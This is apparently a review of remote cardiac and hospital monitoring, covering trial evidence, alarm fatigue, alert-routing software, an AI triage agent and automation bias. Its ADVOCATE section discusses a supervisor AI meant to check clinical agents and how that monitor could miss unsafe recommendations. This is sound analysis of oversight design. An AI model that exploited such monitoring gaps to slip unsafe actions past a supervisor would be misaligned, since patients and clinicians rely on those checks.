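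For most alerts this is still much better than waiting for the next appointment. In the TRUST trial, described by Watanabe and colleagues, doctors responded to new arrhythmias after a median of one day with remote monitoring and 35.5 days without it. In another trial, CONNECT, the median time to a clinical decision fell from 22 days to 4.6. The weekend gap matters most for faults the patient can't feel. Someone who gets repeated shocks will probably call an ambulance, but someone whose ICD can no longer deliver a shock may notice nothing. For this reason Ferrick and colleagues want clinics to tell patients plainly that remote monitoring is not an emergency service, and to make sure patients have a separate plan for emergencies.

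Staffing makes round-the-clock monitoring difficult. Ferrick and colleagues recommend three full-time staff for every 1,000 patients. Measurements of staff time suggested that remote and in-person checks together need about 1.3 in Europe and 1.6 in the United States, and they added an allowance for other tasks, leave and possible weekend work. But keeping one person on duty day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week each, before any holidays. A clinic with 1,000 patients and the recommended three staff couldn't cover every hour even if they did nothing else.

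Ten such clinics could share one person to read alerts at night, each paying a tenth of the cost. But only 27% of the British specialists Ahmad and colleagues surveyed agreed that regional centres should manage remote monitoring, the lowest support for any of the 114 statements. The specialists also reached no consensus on paying outside companies to sort transmissions.

### Whether clinics follow the guidance

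Allred, Seiler and colleagues (2025), in *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices*, surveyed 471 clinic staff in 44 countries, starting a few months after the 2023 statement came out. Of those who answered the question, 71% knew about the statement. Some 42% said their clinic had too few staff. Ferrick and colleagues consider an office visit every two years enough for a stable patient with a reliable connection and no recent alerts. But only 5% of respondents scheduled ICD visits that far apart, while 91% scheduled them once or twice a year, even though most said few routine visits led to any medical action.

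Only 29% of respondents said that their clinic tracked its performance, and those clinics mostly counted patients, transmissions and visits. Clinics that don't measure how long alerts wait cannot know whether they meet the one-day standard. The Sicilian physicians' median of 11 days may not have been unusual. The survey probably makes clinics look better than they are, because its organisers recruited partly through a professional society whose members are more likely than others to know the guidance. Some of the researchers work for Medtronic, which sells monitored implants.

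### Reading less

Most transmissions that clinics read don't change a patient's care. Ahmad and colleagues cite a figure of 6.6% for scheduled transmissions that do, and each transmission takes 5 to 30 minutes to review and act on. Staff therefore spend between about 75 minutes and seven and a half hours reviewing and acting on transmissions for each change in care. Ferrick and colleagues cite a study in which two-thirds of transmissions had abnormal findings but only 4.1% had critical ones.

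Loop recorders cause a disproportionate share of the work. These small implants record the heart's rhythm but can't treat it, and they often flag atrial fibrillation that isn't there. In the United States, each patient with a loop recorder requires 9.3 hours of staff time a year, compared with 2.1 for a patient with a pacemaker.

The simplest remedy is to switch off alerts that give the clinic no new information. A patient with permanent atrial fibrillation doesn't need an alert each time the implant detects it. Varma (2023), in *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management*, reports that limiting ICD alerts to a core set, such as shocks, low batteries and lead faults, reduced them to about one per patient per year. A clinic with 1,000 ICD patients would then receive about four each working day, few enough for someone to review each one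 properly. Clinics can also stop scheduled transmissions. Maines, Tomasi and colleagues (2024), in *Remote Monitoring*, describe an Italian clinic that did this for loop recorders and kept only the alerts.

Reducing the number of alerts makes more sense than no longer reading them, because the few useful ones can matter a great deal. In ECOST, a French trial that Watanabe and colleagues discuss, 5.0% of patients with remote monitoring had an inappropriate shock within 27 months, compared with 10.4% of those without it. Staff who see early signs of a failing lead or a fast but harmless rhythm can correct the problem before the ICD delivers a shock.

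### Home monitoring for heart failure

Heart failure trials have tested whether reading data sent from patients' homes reduces deaths. Small early trials were very encouraging. *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care* cites a pooled analysis in which monitored patients had a 34% lower risk of death. Later, larger trials often found no difference.

Two of the best-known trials, Tele-HF and BEAT-HF, enrolled recently hospitalised patients in the United States. In Tele-HF, patients phoned an automated system each day to report their weight and symptoms, and staff at their clinics reviewed the answers on weekdays. In BEAT-HF, nurses at a call centre read daily measurements, followed a protocol and coached patients by phone. Neither approach reduced readmissions or deaths.

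TIM-HF2 had a better result. In this German trial, reported in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018), physicians and nurses staffed a centre in Berlin day and night. Every day, patients sent in their weight, blood pressure, heart trace, blood oxygen and a rating of how they felt. Software used these readings, and a blood test that doctors repeated every three months, to help staff put high-risk patients first. The centre's physicians could change a patient's drugs, ask a local doctor to make a home visit or admit the patient to hospital. Each patient had a mobile phone for calling the centre in an emergency, and a nurse rang them once a month.

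The same group had earlier run TIM-HF, a trial with a similar round-the-clock centre. The table lists results for monitored patients first and usual care second.

| Trial | Patients | Who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF (2010) | 1,653 | Clinic staff, on weekdays | Readmitted or died within 180 days: 52.3% v 51.5% |
| TIM-HF (2011) | 710 | Physicians and nurses, day and night | Odds ratio for death 0.99 (95% CI 0.65–1.48) |
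| BEAT-HF (2016) | 1,437 | Call-centre nurses | Readmitted within 180 days: 50.8% v 49.2% |
| TIM-HF2 (2018) | 1,538 | Physicians and nurses, day and night | Hazard ratio for death 0.70 (95% CI 0.50–0.96) |

In TIM-HF2, 7.9 of every 100 monitored patients died per year, compared with 11.3 under usual care, which is one fewer death for about every 29 patients monitored for a year. On the trial's main measure, monitored patients lost 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned heart-related hospital stays, compared with 24.2 under usual care.

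These results are good but not overwhelming. The confidence interval for the main measure just reaches 1.00, and the reduction in deaths from heart disease was not statistically significant. The analysis also left out patients who never started their assigned care, 31 from the monitored group and two from the other. If the 31 were sicker than average, leaving them out made monitoring look slightly better than it was. Patients and doctors knew who had monitoring, which could have influenced decisions about hospital admission but is less likely to have biased the count of deaths. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research adds, in *telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, that the lack of detail about usual care makes it hard to predict how well the service would work in another country.

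### Why one trial succeeded

*Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure*, a 2026 review, credits the TIM-HF2 result to constant staffing, a response plan and fast treatment changes. TIM-HF also had constant staffing, but its monitored patients were no less likely to die than unmonitored ones, so constant staffing can't be enough by itself.

The two German trials enrolled different patients. TIM-HF accepted people whose last hospital stay for heart failure was up to two years earlier. Afterwards, the researchers found signs of a benefit in those who had been in hospital recently and didn't have major depression, so they designed TIM-HF2 around that group. Recently hospitalised patients are more likely to deteriorate within the year, which gives staff more crises to prevent. But Tele-HF and BEAT-HF also chose recently hospitalised patients and found no benefit, so patient selection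 can't fully explain the German trials' different results.

Better data might have helped. In Tele-HF, 14% of the monitored group never used the phone system, and by the final week only 55% were using it at least three times a week, so staff had fewer readings to respond to. Yet *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* reports that in TIM-HF, 81% of monitored patients sent at least 70% of their daily data but did no better than unmonitored patients. TIM-HF2 added oxygen readings and the blood test, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the rest of the programme.

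Authority to change treatment is the most plausible of the remaining differences, but the direct evidence for it is weak. In OptiLink, a trial with 1,002 German patients, implants sent an alert when fluid seemed to be building up in the lungs. Monitoring had no significant effect overall. Calvanese and colleagues cite a later analysis in which patients whom staff contacted appropriately after an alert had a hazard ratio of 0.61 (0.39–0.95) for cardiovascular death or a first hospital stay. But this comparison was not randomised. Patients who answer the phone and follow advice may be likely to do well anyway, and clinics that respond properly to alerts may give better care in other ways.

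Part of the benefit in TIM-HF2 may have come from its monthly calls and patient teaching rather than from alerts. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) describes INH, a German trial in which nurses phoned patients regularly and taught them to watch their own weight and symptoms, with no automatic transmission of data. The combined measure of death or readmission didn't improve, but fewer patients died.

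The best explanation is probably the combination of round-the-clock physicians and high-risk patients, which only TIM-HF2 had. Many of TIM-HF's patients were at lower risk, and the American trials had no centre with round-the-clock physicians. Four trials are too few to establish this, and none varied the centre's hours or powers while keeping everything else the same.

Implant monitoring gives some support to the idea that patients' risk matters. In IN-TIME, a 664-patient trial described by Spethmann and colleagues, implants sent data every day and nurses interviewed patients when something looked wrong. Over a year, 3.0% of monitored patients died, compared with 8.2% of the others. *Implant-based multi-parameter telemonitoring of patients with heart failure and a defibrillator* suggests that the trial may have succeeded partly because its patients were at higher risk than those in similar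 studies. However, monitoring didn't significantly reduce hospital admissions for heart failure, the effect one would most expect if early treatment was preventing crises. The implant maker Biotronik paid for the trial.

More recent results are mixed. Calvanese and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which treatment guided by signs of fluid build-up from implants reduced deaths and heart-failure admissions taken together. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* reports that a year of telemedicine did not reduce deaths over 33 months, although the patients who received it may have been sicker to begin with. It also notes that the benefit in TIM-HF2 had disappeared a year after the service stopped. This suggests that patients need continuing monitoring, but the same pattern would also appear if part of the original difference were due to chance.

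In 2020, although the evidence was still uncertain, the committee that decides what Germany's public health insurance covers made telemonitoring part of standard care for high-risk patients whose hearts pump weakly.

### Alarm fatigue

A clinic that has cut back its ICD alerts may get four a day for 1,000 patients, while a hospital monitor can sound a hundred times a day for one bed. A nurse in a Swedish study compared the effect on staff to "the boy who cried wolf".

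*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms in three emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical alarms, which sound when the monitor can't get a reading, often because a sensor has come loose. At the two busier hospitals, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average.

Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. A quarter of the less severe alarms went unconfirmed for more than 14 minutes. An extra 100 alarms an hour added less than a second to the median confirmation time for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the less severe ones.

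These staff therefore kept answering the alarms that mattered most and let the others wait, which is a sensible way to handle a stream of mostly false alarms. Fatigue may not have caused the slowdown, since hours with many alarms are also hours with many sick patients, when alarms have to wait while nurses finish other work. Confirming an alarm also doesn't show that anyone helped the patient, and Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were real or whether any delay did harm.

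Adjusting alarm limits and preparing the skin so that electrodes stick properly are simple remedies, and they reduced heart-monitor alarms by 9 to 50% in earlier studies. Staff in the Swedish departments said they rarely adjusted the limits to the individual patient, even when they expected the alarms. Some also put patients on monitors mainly for reassurance, and a trainee doctor said that deciding to take a patient off a monitor is harder than deciding to put one on.

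Assigning someone to answer alarms could also help. No one in these departments was assigned to watch the central screens, and almost everyone interviewed thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said alarms could go unanswered because each person thought they were somebody else's problem. In Sicily, transmissions waited for days while three physicians shared the reading, but the delay almost vanished once a nurse had to read them daily.

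### What a person adds and what it costs

Staff with access to the medical record can often resolve an alert without contacting anyone, because the record may show that the problem is old or that a doctor recently changed the treatment. If the record doesn't explain the alert, a phone call to the patient may. For example, rising fluid levels can mean that the heart is getting weaker or that the patient has stopped taking their tablets. The sensor reading can look the same in both cases, but the first patient may need a higher dose, while the second needs help taking the dose already prescribed.

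The right response also depends on what the patient wants. If someone with advanced heart failure has decided against another hospital stay, an alert that would normally lead to admission should instead lead to treatment for breathlessness at home. On practical matters, all of the British specialists agreed that staff should tell patients about the driving rules that apply after an ICD has treated them.

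But human judgement varies. In MANAGE-HF, a study of 200 patients with implants, clinicians had to assess each heart-failure alert within three days. They increased medication in 74% of cases, usually drugs that remove fluid, but approaches varied widely between centres and patients. Calvanese and colleagues report 67% fewer heart-failure hospital stays than before the study. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people who join a study after a bad year often do better the next year.

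A centre's cost depends mostly on its hours. Keeping one physician on duty day and night takes 4.2 full-time posts. If the TIM-HF2 result held for a centre with 1,000 similar patients, about 35 fewer would die each year, or about eight for each of those posts. Nurses, equipment and extra treatment would add considerably to the cost, but a health service would probably still consider the money well spent. Nobody knows how many of those lives depend on the night shift. A centre open only during weekday office hours would need about a quarter of the posts, and it might save nearly as many people if most of the benefit comes from daily reading, prompt changes of treatment and a monthly call.

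## Software that sorts alerts and sends them on

Staff at a monitoring centre spend much of their time reading alerts that need no action. Software can take over some of that reading, either by closing alerts or by choosing who should see them. It can work all night for very little money, but if the software closes an alert for a real event, nobody may look at that event.

### Fixed rules for patients at home

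Even simple rules can remove most alerts. In *Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Feasibility of a Novel Clinical Decision*, Alcoceba-Herrero, Coco-Martín and colleagues (2024) followed people isolating at home with COVID-19 in Valladolid, Spain. Everyone reported symptoms through an app and received phone calls from their health centre. Half, chosen at random, were also due to get a smartwatch and a fingertip oxygen sensor. Software compared the readings with fixed limits. For example, blood oxygen below 94% produced a mild or moderate alert, and below 92% a severe one.

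The 103 monitored patients who completed the trial produced 60,618 device alerts, nearly 590 each. The software closed 57,657 of these (95%) as technical, without telling staff. Some came from faulty readings. For others, the app had asked the patient a question, such as whether they were exercising, and the answer explained the reading. That left 2,961 alerts for people to handle, about 29 per patient.

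Of those, 405 were severe. The software passed a severe alert to the emergency service only if the patient confirmed it, which happened five times. The service phoned all five patients and decided that none needed further care. Health-centre staff looked at the other 400 alerts on a screen, judged that the readings had been brief disturbances, and phoned the patient in about two-thirds of cases.

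Alcoceba-Herrero and colleagues conclude that no severe alert reached the emergency service unnecessarily. By the usual definition, all five severe alerts were false alarms, although each took only a phone call to settle. The trial's main weakness is that nobody in either group developed pneumonia or went into hospital, probably because most participants were vaccinated. The trial therefore shows that the filter saved work but not that it was safe, since software that closed every alert would have had the same clinical results.

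The Spanish software calls for help only if the patient agrees, whereas the Google watch calls unless the wearer objects. Asking first suits an illness that usually worsens over hours or days, but a patient whose oxygen has fallen far enough to cause confusion may not answer the app. Nobody then responds until someone at the health centre handles the alert. Calling the emergency service about every unconfirmed severe alert would have added 400 calls about people who stayed well. Limiting this to alerts for low oxygen would have added at most 108 such calls, which might be a better compromise.

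### Straight to the response team

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the ward when a patient is getting worse. Usually a nurse or doctor has to notice the problem and call the team. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, now uses software that notifies the team directly.

The software is the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the electronic record system that many American hospitals buy from Epic. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains that the index combines 31 items from the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments, into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When a patient's score passes 60, the software notifies the team on duty by phone. It does not notify them if the patient is already in intensive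 care, is receiving only comfort care, or has had another rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

The hospitals considered sending these alerts to the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor, but chose the response team to avoid delays and extra administrative work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. The message includes the main reason for the alert, so the team has some idea what to look for.

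The results appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. The in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts began. The response team evaluated the patient in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, with no significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

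This was a before-and-after comparison in which hospitals started at different times. The group's main hospital began a pilot in May 2023, three more tested the alerts later that year, and the system was live throughout the group by March 2024. A staggered start helps because researchers can use the hospitals still waiting to detect changes that would have happened anyway, such as a milder winter for infections. But the rollout took only about ten months, and the group was also finishing its installation of Epic's record system.

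The patients also differed between the two periods. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, the adjusted reduction means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, rather than 4.5.

Even that reduction is hard to credit to the notifications alone. The hospitals also trained clinicians to use the score and put alerts in the electronic record, and the researchers attribute the benefit to the whole package. The results support this explanation. For every 100 patients, only about 12 more saw the response team. To prevent all 3.3 deaths, those extra visits would have had to save more than a quarter of the additional patients, but only 23% of high-risk patients had been dying before. The team may have picked out patients who were much sicker than average, or reached others sooner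 than before. But trained ward staff probably also prevented some of the deaths.

Training could also have improved the figures without preventing any deaths. Staff who know about the score may measure vital signs more often and catch more brief abnormalities. Moderately ill patients would then score above 60 more often, which would lower the death rate among "high-risk" patients even if no patient's outcome changed.

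After the change, the team still did not evaluate the patient in 62.5% of high-risk stays. The software had held back some notifications, and in other cases the team may have read the record or phoned the ward and decided not to come. So people still decide whether to respond to the automatic notifications.

### A nurse reads the alert first

Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital operator, added a human check to a similar system in northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes the programme, called Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, software estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours, and it sends an alert if that chance is 8% or more. At that threshold the software detects 49% of deteriorations and produces about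 one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

The alert goes to a specially trained nurse outside the hospital, who reviews the patient's record and then contacts a rapid-response nurse on the ward. The ward nurse assesses the patient and calls the physician, who can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange an urgent discussion about palliative care. The remote nurse follows the case to make sure the ward completes each step. Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff to avoid alarm fatigue.

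Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar compared two groups of hospital stays in which patients reached the score that triggers an alert. In 15,487 stays, an alert led to a response. The other 28,462 were at hospitals that had not yet started the programme or came from the year before the rollout. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the patients with active alerts had died, compared with 20.4% of the others. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower for patients with active alerts (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

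The study also looked for harm to other patients, which most studies of alerts don't measure. Among the roughly 505,000 stays that never reached the alert threshold, the death rate hardly changed, with a relative risk of 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02). These patients took very slightly longer to leave hospital, but there was no sign that the programme had saved some patients at the expense of others.

Kaiser's longer rollout makes its comparison more convincing than New Jersey's, because the later hospitals had no alerts for up to two and a half years after the first one started. The rollout was not a randomised trial, although the first three hospitals started in random order. Escobar could not find consistent changes in measurements or treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and accepts that a general change in hospital culture might be responsible. The response nurses were on duty day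 and night and had no regular patients, so part of the benefit may come from having a nurse free to respond.

### Which route is better

At Stanford Hospital, the Epic score triggered an alert to the patient's own nurse and physician, who met and worked through a checklist (*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, 2024). The result was a rate of care escalation 10.4 percentage points lower among patients at the alert threshold (HealthITAnalytics, *Clinical deterioration AI contributes to reduced care escalation risk*).

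Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised trial with 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis (*A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*). The software either sent its alerts about a patient to the response team or hid them.

| Programme | Who received the alert | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Response team | Before and after, 11 hospitals | Odds of death in hospital 18% lower |
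| Kaiser | Remote nurse, then response nurse | Staggered start, 19 hospitals | Risk of death within 30 days 16% lower |
| Stanford | Patient's nurse and physician | Not randomised, one hospital | Escalations 10.4 points lower |
| Barnes-Jewish | Response team | Randomised, 571 patients | No fewer deaths or intensive care transfers |

An 18% reduction in odds from New Jersey's starting point is about a 14% reduction in risk, close to Kaiser's 16%. But each programme compared its own route only with having no such alerts. The programmes also used different scores and thresholds, counted deaths over different periods and worked with different staff. Kaiser's results might have been better, worse or the same if it had sent its alerts directly to the ward.

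The Barnes-Jewish trial was far too small to show that direct alerts fail. Detecting a 16% reduction in a death rate of about 20% takes roughly 4,600 patients. But the trial does raise a doubt about workload. Nadler, a physician who reviewed it, cites figures showing that only 15.2% of the same system's alerts preceded a transfer to intensive care and 10.4% preceded a death. Nadler thinks the alerts took staff time without improving a response system that already worked.

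The best evidence that early warnings can save lives comes from a newer trial, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch. It randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use software that looks for warning signs in nurses' notes. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the software and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. This strengthens the case for such software but does not show who should receive the alert. To find out, hospitals would have to randomly assign units to send alerts either directly to the team or to a remote nurse first, using the same score and threshold in both groups.

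Until someone does that, the choice mostly depends on staff time. These scores give hours of warning, so spending a few minutes reading the record does little harm. The team can also easily cut a visit short if the patient is well. At Kaiser's alert rate, a hospital with 350 patients would get about ten new alerts a day, which a dedicated team could probably manage without a filter. Remote nurses make more sense where the team is busy or where many hospitals can share the cost, as Kaiser's 21 do. Escobar notes that many hospitals could not afford the arrangement.

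### An AI agent that reads the record

A score combines the same items for every patient, but a nurse can look up whatever seems relevant, such as a recent change of medicine or last week's phone call. AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out several steps, can now do some of this searching too.

Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an agent called Sentinel on 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight from 340 patients of AnsibleHealth, a US company that monitors people with chronic illnesses at home. Sentinel used the language model Claude Opus 4.6, which could call 21 tools. Seventeen retrieved patient data, such as diagnoses, medicines, past readings, clinical notes and records of phone calls. The other four looked up diagnosis codes and handled files. The agent always checked five basic parts of the record and then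 decided what else to look at, making about ten tool calls per reading. It had access only to information that existed when the patient took the reading.

Sentinel sorts readings into four levels:

- Emergency: contact the patient within 60 minutes.
- Urgent: contact the patient within 24 hours.
- Monitor: review within 14 days.
- Not an issue: no action.

Six clinicians rated the same readings, with three clinicians rating each one, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct. Thirty-three readings had no majority, which left 467. Sentinel gave the emergency rating to 23 of the 24 readings that the clinicians considered emergencies. It rated 88.5% of the readings that needed contact within a day as urgent or emergency, and gave lower ratings to 85.7% of those that didn't. The median time was 94.5 seconds, a negligible delay when the shortest deadline is an hour. The average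 cost was $0.34 a reading, or about $124,000 a year for a service with 1,000 readings a day, excluding equipment, oversight and the staff who respond.

Sentinel rated 12.6% of the 500 readings as emergencies and another 20.6% as urgent. At those rates, 1,000 readings a day would require those staff to make 126 contacts within the hour and 206 within the day. The clinicians' majority rating agreed with only 23 (41%) of the 56 emergency ratings for which a comparison was possible.

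Kim and colleagues also tried simple rules with fixed limits, which flagged 102 of the 104 readings that needed contact within a day, while Sentinel flagged 92. But the rules also flagged 148 readings that could have waited, compared with Sentinel's 52. Using Sentinel instead of the rules would avoid 96 false alarms but miss ten more readings that needed contact within a day. That is worthwhile if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. At most one of Sentinel's misses was an emergency, so using it is probably worthwhile for many services, but a service with enough staff to handle the extra alarms might reasonably prefer the rules.

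In one case, an 87-year-old woman's weight reading was 72 kg, and most of the clinicians who rated it saw no issue. Sentinel found that she had left hospital the day before and had gained more than 5 kg in about two days, which suggested that fluid was building up. It rated the reading urgent, and two physicians who later reviewed the case thought it was at least that serious. But it is easy to overrate the agent based on this case, because the fixed limits included a gain of more than 2 kg in two days, so a simple rule should also have flagged her.

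### Did the agent beat the clinicians?

Kim and colleagues report that Sentinel detected 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians 60.0% in a leave-one-out comparison. They judged each clinician against the other two who had rated the same reading. If those two agreed that it was an emergency, the clinician had to agree as well, and choosing a lower level counted as a miss. If the two disagreed, the researchers did not count that reading. They then judged Sentinel against the same pairs.

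This produced 40 comparisons, of which Sentinel got 39 right and the clinicians 24. The 40 comparisons come from 24 readings. When all three clinicians called a reading an emergency, it counted three times, as a success for each of them. When only two did, it counted once, as a failure for the third. The totals therefore imply that the clinicians were unanimous about eight readings and split two to one on the other 16, and that those 16 dissents are the emergencies they "missed".

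So the 60% measures how often clinicians disagreed about the top level, and is a poor guide to how many patients they would have left in danger. One nurse practitioner accounted for seven of the 16 misses, but rated 20 of 21 readings that needed contact within a day as urgent or emergency, more than Sentinel did. This reviewer seems to have recognised that patients needed help but reserved "emergency" for more serious cases. Sentinel used the label more readily, which raises its sensitivity and also its number of false emergencies.

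The clinicians also worked under unusual conditions. They saw a prepared summary with charts, diagnoses and notes, while Sentinel searched the record. They had no time limit, but their median times ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. Someone rating hundreds of old readings may look less closely than someone responsible for the patient. But a clinician at work would have to find the information first and might skip some of it.

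AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and all its authors work there, including the six clinicians. The clinicians did not see Sentinel's ratings when rating the readings, which limits the scope for bias. Two physicians later reviewed the 17 readings that Sentinel had placed at least two levels above the majority, and eventually agreed that all 17 deserved a higher level than the majority had given. But they could see Sentinel's reasoning, and people tend to follow a machine's output. They also chose Sentinel's level or a higher one for only 11 of the 17.

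With only 24 emergencies, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to nearly 100%. In a separate test, the researchers ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings, and it gave the same level all five times for 83 of them. These results apply to one model and one company's patients, so a service that changed the model would need to test Sentinel again.

The study makes a good case that an agent can filter readings better than simple rules when staff are short of time, but it does not show that patients live longer or stay out of hospital. Kim and colleagues hope that Sentinel could do at lower cost what round-the-clock physicians did in the successful German heart-failure trial. But those physicians could also change a patient's medicines, while Sentinel only sorts readings. If that authority is what helped the German patients, better sorting alone will not produce the same benefit.

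### Agents that can change treatment

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, plans to give agents some of that authority. It has chosen the teams for ADVOCATE, a four-year programme worth $62.7 million. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, will each build an agent that looks after people with heart failure between visits and calls in the clinical team when necessary. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the agents should be able to change appointments, medicines, diet and exercise on their own.

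The companies are taking different approaches to safety. Atman Health's agent will talk with patients by voice and choose the questions most likely to help with a diagnosis, while an engine based on medical evidence guides its decisions. Tempus will add continuous monitoring to its existing health app. Updoc will use a language model to talk to the patient, but every proposed action must first pass a set of rules written by clinicians. This check takes almost no time and always applies the same standard, but it can only stop mistakes that the clinicians thought of.

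ADVOCATE will also pay for a second AI to supervise the agents. A team at Stanford University will build it to filter for unusual cases, screen them with rules, and then use a more powerful agent to investigate and give reasons for each finding. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the programme, told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisor would be harder to build than the heart-failure agents (*The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*).

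A supervisor of this kind could take over much of the routine auditing from people. Suppose the agents make 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe. No clinic could afford to pay a physician to read them all, but software can check each one against the patient's kidney tests, allergies and other medicines. If it catches 90% of the unsafe recommendations, ten get through. It might also detect patterns across thousands of patients that no single clinician would see, such as an agent that starts raising doses too quickly after an update.

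These figures assume that the supervisor and the agents make different mistakes. If half of the unsafe recommendations instead come from errors in the record, such as a wrong weight or a medicine that the patient no longer takes, a supervisor that reads the same record will miss all 50 of them. Even if it catches 90% of the others, 55 unsafe recommendations get through instead of ten. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* required any organisation that bid to build both an agent and the supervisor to submit technically independent proposals. That should reduce shared faults in the software, but not in the data. A nurse who phones the patient and asks which tablets are in the cupboard gets information that neither AI has unless one of them asks the same question.

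The supervisor will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 safe recommendations, it will produce 495 false alarms and 90 correct flags, so about 15% of its flags will be right. If a clinician reviews all 585, the supervisor has cut the number of recommendations to read by 94%, but a person is still needed. If the supervisor blocks whatever it flags, 495 patients will have a safe change of treatment delayed or cancelled.

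The three stages are meant to reserve the most intensive investigation for the cases that need it. But if only unusual cases go past the first filter, a mistake that looks ordinary will never reach the best checker, such as a standard dose of a common heart drug for a patient who should not have it. The supervisor may also struggle to catch an agent's omissions. If an agent never asks a patient about breathlessness, there may be no recommendation for it to check.

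ARPA-H wants the supervisor to detect unsafe recommendations in real time, but detecting one does not stop it. For many changes to heart-failure treatment, a warning an hour after the recommendation would still be useful because someone could phone the patient before the next dose. An hour could be too long if an agent has told a patient with chest pain to rest at home. The agents therefore need their own rules for passing emergencies to a person immediately, as well as a supervisor to watch for mistakes.

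ADVOCATE should at least produce better evidence than the Sentinel study. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the technology independently, and the health systems that test it were not allowed to bid to build it. Duke University will test it across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente will first use the agents in shadow mode, where they make recommendations that do not affect care, and then run randomised trials. The developers must submit an agent to the Food and Drug Administration within 24 months of receiving their contracts.

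Shadow mode will show how often clinicians disagree with the agents, and the trials can show whether patients do better. To find out what the supervisor misses, clinicians would also need to review a random sample of the recommendations it let through, without knowing that it had approved them.

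## How well people check a machine's decision

A clinician who reviews an AI's recommendation usually sees it before forming an opinion. This saves time but makes the clinician more likely to agree with a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of other evidence. It leads people to act on wrong alerts and to do nothing when the machine fails to send an alert it should have sent.

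Both errors make a human check less useful. If reviewers accept wrong alerts, the check stops fewer false alarms, which lowers c in the act-or-check rule. The rule doesn't cover events the software misses, because it applies only after an alert. A reviewer who relies on the software to notice events will miss them too.

### Acting on a wrong alert

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half got ordinary suggestions, and half got suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average reasoning scores of 84.9% with the ordinary suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed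 ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the three unaltered cases contributed nothing to the difference, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

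A warning next to the advice seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 physicians and a similar design. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had a good chance of detecting them, whereas the light would be green for a mistake that all the models tend to make.

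People can be biased towards a machine and still do better with it on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI improves average accuracy if it is right more than 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so it would have to be right more than 42% of the time to help them on average.

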